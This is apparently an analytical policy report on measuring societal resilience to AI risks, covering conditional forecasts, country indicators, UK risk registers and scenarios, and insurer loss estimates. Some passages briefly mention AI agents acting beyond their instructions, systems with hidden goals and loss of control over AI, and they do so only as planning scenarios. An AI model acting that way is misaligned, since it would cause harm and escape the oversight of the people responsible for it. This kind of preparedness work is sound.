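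The doubled risk comes from a further question about how forecasters would estimate the outbreak risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial gave different results. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did (compared with 5% of those with only the internet), and 1.3% if 50% did. The estimated risk therefore rose roughly fourfold when the success rate with AI rose tenfold.

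The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% if the study were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated newer models on benchmarks, so a repeat would be a useful test of whether they have now overcorrected.

The outbreak estimates will be almost impossible to check, because at these rates it would take centuries of similar years to tell a forecast of 0.3% from one of 0.7%. If there is no such outbreak in 2028, the first will score 0.000009 and the second 0.00005. If there is one, the first will score 0.994 and the second 0.986.

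### Forecasts that depend on a decision

A developer or minister usually wants to compare the chance of harm if a company releases a model with the chance if it does not. At most one of these two conditional forecasts can ever be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack if the company releases the model and 4% if it keeps the model internal. If the company releases it, researchers can score the 10% forecast but not the 4% one, so they cannot directly check the six-point difference that the developer or minister wanted to know. On a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, the organisers have to refund all bets that depended on the condition that did not occur.

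A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a condition may come true for reasons that also affect the outcome. For example, developers tend to release the models they consider safe.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Half of a company's models are safer and half are riskier. Thieves or staff could misuse even a withheld model, so the yearly chance of a serious incident is 1% for a safer withheld model and 10% for a riskier one. Releasing a model doubles that chance, to 2% or 20%. The company releases 90% of the safer models and 10% of the riskier ones.

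- Chance of an incident if released: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%
- Chance of an incident if withheld: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

A forecaster who knew only these averages would correctly report that released models have fewer incidents. Someone who relied on that report to decide which models to release would release every model, even though releasing any model doubles its risk.

The forecast linking uplift to outbreaks has a similar weakness. If a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the models would probably also have become better at other tasks that matter for an outbreak, such as planning and finding suppliers. The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% may reflect those improvements too, so it does not measure the effect of laboratory skill alone.

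One remedy is to ask for separate forecasts under different background conditions. Separate forecasts for safer and riskier models would have revealed the doubling. But ten yes-or-no background facts produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. AI systems could answer them all cheaply, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several now match superforecasters on ordinary questions. The institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and it is preparing a new test.

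The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens in each case.

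## Country-level indicators of vulnerability and capacity

Forecasting how an AI model will affect a country requires assumptions about both the model and the country, such as how quickly its hospitals install software fixes or how much medicine it keeps in reserve. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework of Gandhi and colleagues is a method for measuring these conditions instead of assuming them. It is still a prototype that they have tried only on Australia, and nobody has yet shown that its indicators predict harm from AI.

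### Ideas from disaster research

Engineers, social scientists and governments have long tried to measure societal resilience, meaning how well communities cope with outside shocks such as natural disasters. Bengio and colleagues also apply the term to AI, and include measures as different as screening orders for synthetic DNA and teaching media literacy. They describe current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

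"Resilience" can mean a quality that a community has, the process of recovering, or a successful recovery. Indicators measure the quality before a shock, in the hope that it predicts the recovery. Gandhi and colleagues drew mainly on research that measures resilience in this way for shocks with few precedents, because AI policymakers often have little past evidence to use.

Their framework sorts indicators into the three categories already described: vulnerability, coping capacity for the immediate response to a shock, and adaptive capacity for the longer term. Coping and adapting can conflict. For example, a hospital copes with a cyberattack by getting its old system running again, but it may have to replace that system to be safer next time. Many disaster researchers treat the capacity for such deep change as a separate "transformative" capacity, but Gandhi and colleagues count it as adaptive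 for now. In an earlier workshop abstract, they used vulnerability, "resilience capital" and "transformation potential" instead, so the current categories are one reasonable choice among several.

To apply the framework, assessors first define what they want to know, using an account of how the harm would come about. They then choose measurable stand-ins. With scam messages, for example, coping capacity is the ability to limit losses after a theft, which nobody can observe directly. The share of stolen money that banks recover within a month would be a good stand-in. The number of fraud investigators would be a weaker one, because they might be badly trained or overworked.

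The prototype covers cyberattacks, and chemical and biological attacks. These are some of its suggested indicators:

| | Cyber risks | Chemical and biological risks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Share of people who use the internet or bank online; share of firms that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; population density; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Arrangements for tracking and answering incidents; number of security professionals; how widely organisations install software fixes | Emergency plans; stocks of medicines and antidotes; trained doctors and first responders |
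| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future security staff; protection of critical infrastructure; use of AI in defence | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term planning for health emergencies; AI-assisted disease monitoring |

Some vulnerability indicators apply to both kinds of risk, including national income per person, tax revenue as a share of the economy, and measures of democracy and peace. Assessors can get the data from official statistics, or from questionnaires that local officials or outside experts fill in. They can present the result as a score or a label such as "high readiness".

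### Use by a developer and by a ministry

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust safeguards to the vulnerabilities of different countries. For example, a developer releasing a model that can find some kinds of software flaw might give this risk lower priority if the countries where it will offer the model are well defended. If they are poorly defended, it might run more cybersecurity tests or train the model to refuse more requests.

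Attackers and victims are often in different countries. A criminal in a well-defended country can use a model against a hospital in a poorly defended one. If the developer made the model stricter only for users in the second country, it would hamper that country's own security staff and barely slow the criminal. Country profiles are therefore more useful for deciding how strict a safeguard should be everywhere than for varying it by country. For a model with downloadable weights, the developer would have to consider the least protected countries an attacker could reach, including those where it has no customers.

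A ministry can use the same profile without having a particular model in mind. It would look for the weakest indicators and ask what it would cost to improve them, perhaps alongside its national risk register. Many of the remedies, such as larger medical stockpiles, would also help in emergencies unrelated to AI, which makes them easier to justify when nobody knows how capable the next model will be. Where an indicator has no data, the ministry also learns what it needs to start measuring.

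The framework needs three kinds of information that come largely from systems already in use. Data on how many people use AI, what they use it for and how often things go wrong would help assessors decide which risks to include. Timely national statistics would let them score a country. They also need evidence of how harm happens, from incident monitoring and long-term studies of people who use AI, to find out which indicators matter. Governments hold most of the information about preparedness, while developers know more about how people use their models, so neither could supply all the information alone.

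### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected to find public data. They used government publications, international indices and academic studies. For biological risks they relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks and includes the scores behind each total. They found no cybersecurity index with equally useful detail.

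A few of their entries give an idea of the result:

| Category | Finding for Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people | Average in OECD countries: 4.6 |
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of firms with ten or more employees had a cyber incident | Average in OECD countries: 19.5% |
| Coping capacity | 61.1% for health supplies, including stockpiles | 15th in the world |
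| Coping capacity | 1.8 million software developers on the website GitHub | 19th in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | 50% for oversight of biological research that could be misused | 2nd in the world |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | None |

Some of the evidence is thin. The number of GitHub developers stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals, although many developers do not work in security. The measure of medical staff readiness is a survey of six hospitals in Queensland, two of which had held training for chemical or biological emergencies in the past year. For another entry, the language model Claude graded the national plan for such emergencies against a NATO standard and gave it a B minus.

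The trial identified four areas that Australia might improve: medical stockpiles and supply chains; screening of purchases and training for chemical and biological emergencies; cybersecurity practice across government; and the cybersecurity workforce. Gandhi and colleagues did not give Australia a total score or a label. They present the trial as a way to learn about practical problems, and they found several.

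**Overlapping categories.** The score for communicating risks to the public, 100%, appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so adding up the categories would count it twice. Hospital beds appear under vulnerability, although hospitals also need them to cope with a disaster. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge the overlap. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing in response, which would separate it cleanly from capacity, but decided that nobody could measure this in practice.

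**Some of the data are old.** The Global Health Security Index dates from 2021 and the national emergency plan from 2018. Even annual figures can mislead, because they can change a lot in a year. The 15% figure for government bodies with adequate cybersecurity comes from a yearly survey by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency. The figure was 25% a year earlier, and ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) reports 22% for 2025.

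The figure fell in 2024 after ASD made its standard harder to meet in November 2023, for example by no longer accepting some weak methods of confirming a user's identity. ASD gives this change as the main reason the figure has not returned to its 2023 level. The drop does not mean that government computers became less secure, but an assessor who entered the raw percentages would have recorded a loss of capacity just as the government was asking for better protection.

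### Adequate compared with what?

The most serious problem was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined how much resilience a country needs or collected data on other countries, so they could not say whether Australia's capacity was adequate. Many of their sources were rankings, which show only how a country compares with others.

A country can rank high because most others are badly prepared. Australia came second in the world for oversight of risky biological research with a score of only 50%, and it did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in the same year that 15% of government bodies reached the Australian Signals Directorate's standard.

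With written criteria, an assessor can rate a country without looking at any other. Qiao and colleagues used 130 yes-or-no facts to place each of 24 countries, including Australia, in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators. To reach the second-highest tier for laws and policies, for example, a country needs at least one law, bill or rule specific to AI, and at least one investigation or decision about a particular AI product. They used no weights and published no totals or rankings.

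These criteria show little about how an arrangement would perform in a crisis. They also exclude general cybersecurity and data protection rules that do not mention AI, although those rules provide much of a hospital's protection against an AI-assisted attack. The two approaches could therefore give opposite impressions of a country with excellent hospitals and no AI law.

A ministry could also set its baseline from a scenario. Suppose, in a made-up example, that an attack disables the computer systems of 40 hospitals at once and the country's response teams can restore five hospitals a week. The last hospitals would wait eight weeks to get their systems back. A minister can judge whether that is acceptable much more easily than whether a coping score of 0.6 is. The decision is political, like the one on acceptable risk that the UK parliamentary committee wanted its government to make.

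### How weights change the answer

Gandhi and colleagues avoided a total score, but anyone who wants to rank countries has to combine the categories. The table shows two invented countries, scored from 0 to 1, with higher numbers meaning safer. Vulnerability makes a country less safe, so the first row gives a score for low vulnerability.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Low vulnerability | 0.8 | 0.4 |
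| Coping capacity | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive capacity | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Total, equal weights | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Total, coping counts for half and the others a quarter each | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Country A looks safer with equal weights, which give coping 33% of the total, but country B looks safer once coping counts for more than about 38%. Few people could defend one of those figures over the other, so neither country is clearly safer overall.

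Choosing equal weights is also a judgement. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which scores countries on how responsibly they govern AI, gives equal weight to five dimensions. It then applies a penalty to a country's final score based on a separate indicator for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, so good results elsewhere do not fully make up for such systems.

ASD goes further in its own ratings, using a government body's lowest rating as its overall rating instead of an average. It rates each body on eight security measures, such as keeping backups and limiting administrator accounts. On each of seven measures, at least 46% of bodies reached the required level in 2025, but only 22% reached it on all eight. Under the lowest-rating rule, country B would lead by 0.4 to 0.3.

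Taking the lowest score makes sense for cybersecurity, where an attacker can choose the weakest point, but less sense for an epidemic, where extra hospital staff can partly make up for a small stockpile. A single formula is unlikely to work for all risks, because the right one depends on how the harm happens.

Some calculations don't need weights. In the earlier example of scam messages in two countries, exposure, harm per exposure and recovery of the money were quantities in a causal chain. Multiplying them gave a loss in dollars, so nobody had to decide which mattered most. Indicators in natural units, such as the share of stolen money recovered, allow this kind of calculation. A score from 0 to 1 usually doesn't, because nobody knows how much harm the difference between 0.3 and 0.6 represents.

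### Who chooses the risks?

The choice of risks affects the result more than any weight. Gandhi and colleagues took their two risks from the *International AI Safety Report* and AI companies' safety frameworks, so the prototype has the same omissions as those frameworks. It has no indicators for job losses or dependence on chatbots, and none designed for ordinary fraud, though fraud losses depend heavily on the kind of national differences their framework is meant to measure.

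They reply that the two risks are only examples and that coverage should broaden. They considered including loss of control over AI, but found that nobody had yet defined it well enough to describe a country's capacity to deal with it. Their candidates for later versions include emotional dependence, loss of skills and AI failures in financial markets.

They also take seriously the objection by Berman and colleagues that lists of harms leave developers to make judgements that affected communities should make. They answer that the framework is not an exhaustive list, and that communities should help choose and rank the risks. They describe no such consultation in the Australian trial, which relied on published data. Two of the four authors contributed while working at GitHub and Microsoft, and a third is at the UK's AI Security Institute. People with different experience, such as an Australian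 who had lost savings to a scam, might have started with questions about banks rather than nerve agents.

### A version for companies

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) use the framework to examine how a company that offers AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools) makes society more or less resilient. A company increases vulnerability by spreading agents widely and giving them more freedom to act. It adds to coping capacity with tools for stopping an agent or repairing its mistakes, and to adaptive capacity with measures such as outside testing and public incident reports.

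They defined 16 indicators: four for vulnerability, four for coping and eight for adaptive capacity. Most came from recommendations in a risk-management guide by the University of California, Berkeley. They then applied the indicators to Microsoft, which publishes an unusual amount about how it governs AI. They searched 21 Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, and kept and coded 142 excerpts.

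Coverage was strongest where resilience fits Microsoft's product strategy, including tools that give each agent a verified identity, tests of what agents can do, and security products. It was weakest where a commitment would conflict with the company's commercial interests. Simons and colleagues found little on fixed limits that would stop a release, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by an agent, or incident reports that would invite outside scrutiny. For example, Microsoft's highest risk level includes AI that could fully automate AI research, but the company would subject a model at that level to "further review and mitigations" rather than ban it.

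Counting excerpts would not have revealed the finding about commercial interests. Risk thresholds had 25 excerpts, more than any other indicator, although the documents set no firm limit. "Remediation" appeared often, but usually meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating a victim. The finding therefore depends on how Simons and colleagues interpreted the passages, and other readers might interpret some of them differently.

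The method measures only what a company discloses. Microsoft may have shutdown procedures that it doesn't publish, and outsiders can't tell from these documents whether it follows the ones it does. Simons and colleagues treat silence as a sign that a safeguard is less likely to exist. That is more convincing for promises than for security measures, because the public cannot hold a company to an unpublished promise, while a company has good reasons to keep some of its defences secret.

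They also warn against generalising from one company. If other companies have similar incentives, their profiles should have similar gaps. Researchers could check this by applying the same 16 indicators to them, but the comparison would have to allow for some companies publishing more than others.

### Do the indicators predict harm?

The discussion so far assumes that countries with better scores suffer less harm. Nobody has tested this for AI, but COVID-19 was a rough test for the Global Health Security Index, which was first published in October 2019.

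How well the index appeared to predict death rates depended on when in the pandemic researchers checked. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with death rates in the large countries of the European Union and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores had higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores had lower death rates.

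Well-prepared countries looked worse partly because they found more of their cases, and such differences in counting may explain much of the early pattern. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported cases with estimates of the true number of infections. Up to the end of 2021, high-income countries had recorded about 28% of their infections and sub-Saharan Africa less than 0.5%. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 14.9% more complete count of infections.

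After correcting for incomplete counts, age and national income, Ledesma and colleagues found that a 10% higher score on the index was associated with a 15.7% lower death rate in the first 100 days. This supports the index, but the study relied on a statistical model to estimate the true numbers of infections and deaths, and one of the researchers, Nuzzo, co-wrote the index.

*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to the index. It covers excess deaths, the number above what earlier trends would predict, in 59 countries. In 2020 and 2021, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. But the relationship was weaker when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index mainly reflects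 a country's general level of development.

Splitting the sample also makes a modest effect harder to detect, so this result does not prove that preparedness is useless. Both studies relied mainly on the 2021 edition of the index, and a proper test would use scores from before the first deaths. Still, a preparedness index may mostly measure wealth, which matters for AI because high-income countries also had higher overall readiness in the assessment by Qiao and colleagues. If a detailed set of indicators predicts harm no better than national income does, a ministry could use national income instead.

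To validate the AI framework, a study would have to show that it predicts losses better than that simple alternative. Researchers would publish their indicators and weights, score several dozen countries, and wait a year or two. They would then compare losses, such as those from cyberattacks, among countries with similar incomes and use of online services. To test whether the preparedness they measured protects against AI in particular, they could check whether losses rose less in the better-prepared countries after a more capable model became widely available.

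Comparing losses across countries would require measuring them in the same way everywhere, for example by surveying a random sample of firms. Official records depend on how well a country detects and reports incidents, which is one of the capacities being assessed. In Australia, the figure of 30.5% of firms with a cyber incident could mean that the country suffers more attacks than other rich countries, or that its firms notice more of them. Only 35% of Australian government bodies told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) that they reported at least half of the incidents they saw.

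Twenty-four countries are also too few to test many indicators at once. With a sample that size, a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to pass the usual significance test. If researchers tested all 130 facts that Qiao and colleagues collected, and none had any real connection with harm, six or seven would probably pass by chance.

Smaller units would give more data. ASD has yearly ratings for about 180 government bodies, and it can see some attacks through its own monitoring without waiting for reports. It could test whether bodies that reached the required level went on to have fewer or less costly break-ins. ASD would have to do this itself or in confidence, because it keeps individual results secret to avoid helping attackers choose a target.

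Simons and colleagues propose similar checks on the company version. They would check whether independent coders assign the same passages to the same indicators, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents in incident databases. The second check could repeat the early COVID-19 mistake, because a company that scores well for disclosing incidents will have more of them on record.

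Even a good study of chemical and biological attacks would have almost no events to analyse. Researchers would have to rely instead on natural outbreaks and on rehearsals, in which officials can time the delivery of medicine from a warehouse to a hospital.

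## National risk registers, scenarios and preparedness plans

How much medicine a government should stockpile depends on the emergency it is preparing for. Governments choose which emergencies to plan for in two main ways, and the UK uses both for AI. A national risk register describes possible disasters one at a time and rates how likely and how damaging each would be. Scenario planning describes several different futures without estimating how likely each one is.

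### From a possible disaster to a plan

The UK assesses its most serious risks in a classified document and publishes a version of it for emergency planners and businesses. The latest public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

For each risk, officials first choose a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of that risk. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill.

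They then score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, 2 means 0.2–1%, 3 means 1–5%, 4 means 5–25% and 5 means above 25%. Impact includes deaths and injuries, economic cost, the loss of essential services and other harms. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for deliberate attacks, because those threats change faster. An attack with a 3% chance over two years is therefore about two and a half times as likely in any one year as a flood with a 3% chance over five.

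Each risk belongs to one government department, which assesses it and makes sure that plans for response and recovery exist. Independently chaired panels of outside experts challenge the department's work.

The government also checks whether the country could cope. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, officials compared 23 response capabilities with what the worst cases would require. For the first time, a dedicated team tried to find faults in that assessment. Much of the planning deals with consequences that many disasters share. For example, a hospital that loses power needs the same generators whether the cause is a storm or an AI-assisted attack.

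Officials update the risks on a rolling basis. Their worst case for a pandemic was based on influenza before COVID-19 and now allows for all five routes by which a disease can spread. A single worst case can lead planners to prepare for the wrong version of a disaster, and the Cabinet Office is considering using several for each risk. Any changes will start in 2027.

Ratings of likelihood and impact also don't measure how well prepared a country is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2023 that the register should assess existing safeguards, response plans and how fast each emergency would develop. The 2026 edition has more on response capabilities, but the full assessment is internal, so outsiders can't check it.

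### AI as a long-running risk

The register covers "acute" risks, which begin suddenly and need an emergency response. The UK Government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, one that weakens the economy, security or way of life over many years. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of these. The AI chapter has no scores for likelihood or impact, because officials think such scores work less well for problems that are widespread and have no clear end. They reviewed the evidence, held workshops about the future, and mapped how each risk could worsen others. They linked AI to cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and chemical or biological attacks. The chapter also covers jobs, and lists repetitive roles in finance and insurance as especially exposed.

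When a department updates its assessment of an acute risk, it has to show how chronic risks such as AI affect that risk. But the scores are too coarse to reflect most changes. If AI doubled the chance of a particular cyberattack from 2% to 4%, the likelihood score would still be 3.

Some AI incidents would also be acute emergencies. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), noted that AI is listed among the chronic risks. The July guide still lists it there, and the new acute risks it describes include digital failures, interference in democracy and cyberattacks on water supplies, but no accident caused by an AI system acting on its own.

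By October the government was planning for that kind of accident. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", and announced a specialist capability to respond to major ones.

The chronic label suits job losses and growing dependence on AI, which have no starting date, but it is a poor fit for a runaway agent. An entry in the register would oblige a department to describe a worst case, and officials would then have to ask who could respond. Ordinary emergency plans would help to restore a water supply, but they are unlikely to cover identifying the AI model that caused the failure or getting a foreign company to switch it off.

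### Scenarios without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for AI. The office developed the first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI will become and how far countries will cooperate, and gave each one two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. Removing those that made no sense left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties because it separates the number of jobs lost from how widely people use AI.

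| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Jobs | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses concentrated in certain sectors and roles | Safeguards contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Considerable losses | Safeguards struggle with many harms |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Labour markets adapt and many new roles appear | Systems are mostly secure |
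| Transformation Economy | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | Systems are generally safe |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Widespread losses | AI systems with hidden goals pose severe risks |

The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see how it would fare. For example, a ministry might plan to retrain 50,000 people a year for office work. The plan might be adequate in Slow Burn, but in Transformation Economy AI can do most remote work from 2029, so people would be training for jobs that were about to disappear. The ministry might switch to shorter courses, which it could redirect quickly.

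Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists questions departments should ask about each scenario, including what they would need to measure to know it was approaching. It also describes "backcasting", in which a team picks a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

The project's scope did not include estimating how likely each of the five scenarios is. The Government Office for Science argues that scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, which more data or calculation cannot remove. Forecasts of AI's effects have a poor record, which gives that argument some support. If a policy works in all five scenarios, planners do not need to know how likely each one is.

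Spending decisions are harder to make without probabilities for the scenarios. For example, a £100 million reserve that would save £2 billion in the Take-Off scenario and nothing in the other four is worth buying only if Take-Off has at least a 5% chance. Officials who decline to estimate that chance still make an assumption about it when they approve or reject the money.

The OECD has a simpler set of scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) mainly varies whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines each scenario with the OECD's trial indicators of AI capability. This makes it easier to see later which scenario came closest, but leaves users to work out more of the social effects.

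### What exercises have changed

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set of scenarios to test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. This is evidence that officials find the scenarios helpful, which is weaker than evidence that they changed a policy. The OECD states that its own scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

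Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, is the clearest example of a rehearsal affecting a plan. It ran over three main days and involved national departments, the devolved governments, local responders, businesses, charities and academics. The Cabinet Office used early findings from the exercise in the pandemic strategy it published in March 2026. The full report is due this winter, so outsiders can't yet trace particular changes to particular findings.

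Rehearsals are good at finding gaps because each participant knows something the others don't. In an exercise where an AI-assisted attack disables patient records in several cities, hospital managers know how long their wards could work on paper, and ambulance crews know where else they could take people. The software supplier can estimate when the records would come back. A regulator may discover that it has no power to order an AI model offline. Patients might point out that pharmacies couldn't fill their repeat prescriptions.

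In England, 38 Local Resilience Forums already bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, and write risk registers for their areas. The government also has an expert panel on how emergencies affect vulnerable people, and charities pass on what they see. The panel and the charities' reports are useful, but they are not the same as having the affected people take part.

An exercise cannot show how likely the event is, because the organisers decide in advance that it happens. Success in an exercise is also weaker evidence about preparedness than failure is. Participants have the advantage of knowing roughly when it will start and that nobody will die, but a phone number or legal power that is missing in the exercise would also be missing in a real emergency.

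### Proposals for making society more resilient

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts a broad range of measures as resilience. In the more specific *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues call for research on repairing software flaws faster, especially in critical infrastructure, and on detecting groups of AI agents working together on an attack. They also call for shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents. They report that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding these flaws protects people only if somebody repairs them before attackers use them.

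Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) argues that a new AI ability appears first in a few leading models and spreads later, and that governments and industry should use the interval to strengthen whatever the ability could be used to attack. This includes protecting critical infrastructure and widely used open-source software, checking customers who order synthetic DNA, and preparing for advances that could weaken encryption. In case safeguards fail, the report also proposes recovery plans, exercises, national contact points and compulsory reporting of critical incidents.

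Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with downloadable weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones, depending on the ability. Legislation can take longer than that, so a government that waited for an ability to appear before drafting a law could easily be too late. Money and powers that officials can use immediately would help more than a law drafted at that point.

Microsoft sells cloud computing and security products, and it would gain customers if governments paid for wider access to AI-based defences. It also builds and sells AI, so it benefits if other organisations share the responsibility for safety. However, some of its proposals would constrain the company. It supports compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, identity checks on buyers of large amounts of computing power, and an externally controlled "safety brake" for high-risk systems.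 Simons and colleagues had found little about emergency shutdown in Microsoft's earlier documents. The proposals should be judged on whether they would work, but the company's interest is a reason to examine closely who would fund them and who would receive the money.

### Who pays for resilience

Much preparedness work benefits people who don't pay for it. Suppose 1,000 companies depend on the same free piece of software, and making it safer would cost $2 million but save each company an expected $10,000. The total saving would be $10 million, five times the cost, but a company that paid for the work alone would lose $1,990,000. Each company does better by waiting for another to pay, so no one makes the software safer. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Countries face it too, because when one country detects a new disease early, the disease is less likely to reach the others.

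The usual remedies are taxes, legal duties and shared funds. As with adaptation, one objection is that the public ends up paying for risks that developers create. The UK's guide describes preparedness as a responsibility that government shares with businesses, charities and households. Sharing it seems fair for floods, which nobody chose to cause, but less obviously fair for a hazard that a company created and profits from. A developer also has less reason to prevent harm if it expects others to bear the losses.

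The objection is right about cost but does not show that resilience is a mistake. Nobody can recall a model after its weights are public, so hospitals will need protection whatever its developer does next. A legislature can have hospitals and software maintainers do the work and charge developers for part of it, through a levy or liability for damage. To set the levy, it would need some idea of how much damage to expect.

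### Asking insurers to cost an AI disaster

Insurers normally estimate losses from past events. According to the economics website EconoFact, they often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes borrowing a method that the US government applies to terrorism.

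After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress created a programme under which the government shares the cost of extreme terrorist attacks with insurers. The Treasury has collected data from insurers every year since 2016, including their estimates of what they would lose in an imaginary attack. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond.

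In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury supplies the coordinates of the crash, the kinds of buildings hit, and the assumption that cloud services return within a week. Each insurer calculates what it would owe for damaged property, lost business and disability claims.

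It then divides the bill. With invented figures, an insurer might face $900 million in claims, pay the first $300 million itself, and pay 20% of the rest:

$300 million + 0.20 × $600 million = $420 million

The government would pay the other $480 million. An outside company combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. In one modelled case, an attack on nuclear power plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

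An AI version could follow the same steps. Officials and AI specialists would write the scenario, perhaps one in which an AI agent spreads through a cloud provider and stops hospital records and card payments for a week. Insurers would estimate the claims, and the Treasury would publish the totals. If most of the losses came from businesses with no offline backup, regulators would know to address that first. Carpenter and colleagues expect this sort of benefit even from rough estimates, because writing the scenario makes people think about countermeasures. War games about losing control of AI already exist, but they don't produce systematic estimates of total losses.

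The terrorism programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year, which is cheap for examining the accounts of nearly a whole industry. By one estimate, more than 700 insurers took part in 2017. By comparison, 57 underwriting firms took part in the 2023 disaster exercises at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be global and that one failure could set off others, but argue that much of the damage would resemble events insurers already study. They add that insuring against terrorism also looked hopeless in 2001. This argument works well for a cyberattack but less well for a lasting loss of control over AI, which might leave no functioning insurance market to estimate the losses. They also think the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears. That would depend on who writes the scenarios, since insurers have to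 price the ones they are given.

The exercise would estimate only the loss from an event, and an insurer also needs to know how likely the event is to set a premium. A $50 billion disaster has an expected cost of $50 million a year if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and $500 million if it is 1 in 100. The insurers would give the same answers in both cases. The probability would have to come from somewhere else, such as a panel of forecasters.

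The totals could also be misleadingly low, because an insurer whose policies exclude damage caused by AI would correctly report that it owed nothing, however great the damage. The Treasury could ask insurers to report uninsured losses as well, but they know much less about those.

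## Usage records, field studies and population statistics after release

Once people use an AI system, researchers can begin to replace forecasts and imagined losses with measurements. Companies log what people do with their products, pollsters and statistical offices ask people whether they use AI, and official figures show changes in jobs and output. Each source covers only part of the path from use to effect, so the main difficulty is connecting them.

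### Linking three kinds of information

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) proposed in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments collect three kinds of information after release and link them to one another and to decisions about safeguards.

| Information | Examples | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How organisations build models into products and services | Amount of use by industry or region; minutes of downtime a month | Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers |
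| How people use the resulting applications | Share of requests about medical problems or job applicants; whether the application can browse the web | Application developers |
| What incidents and impacts follow | Reported harms; accounts closed for misuse; changes in employment or incomes | Partly companies, but mostly whoever observes the effects |

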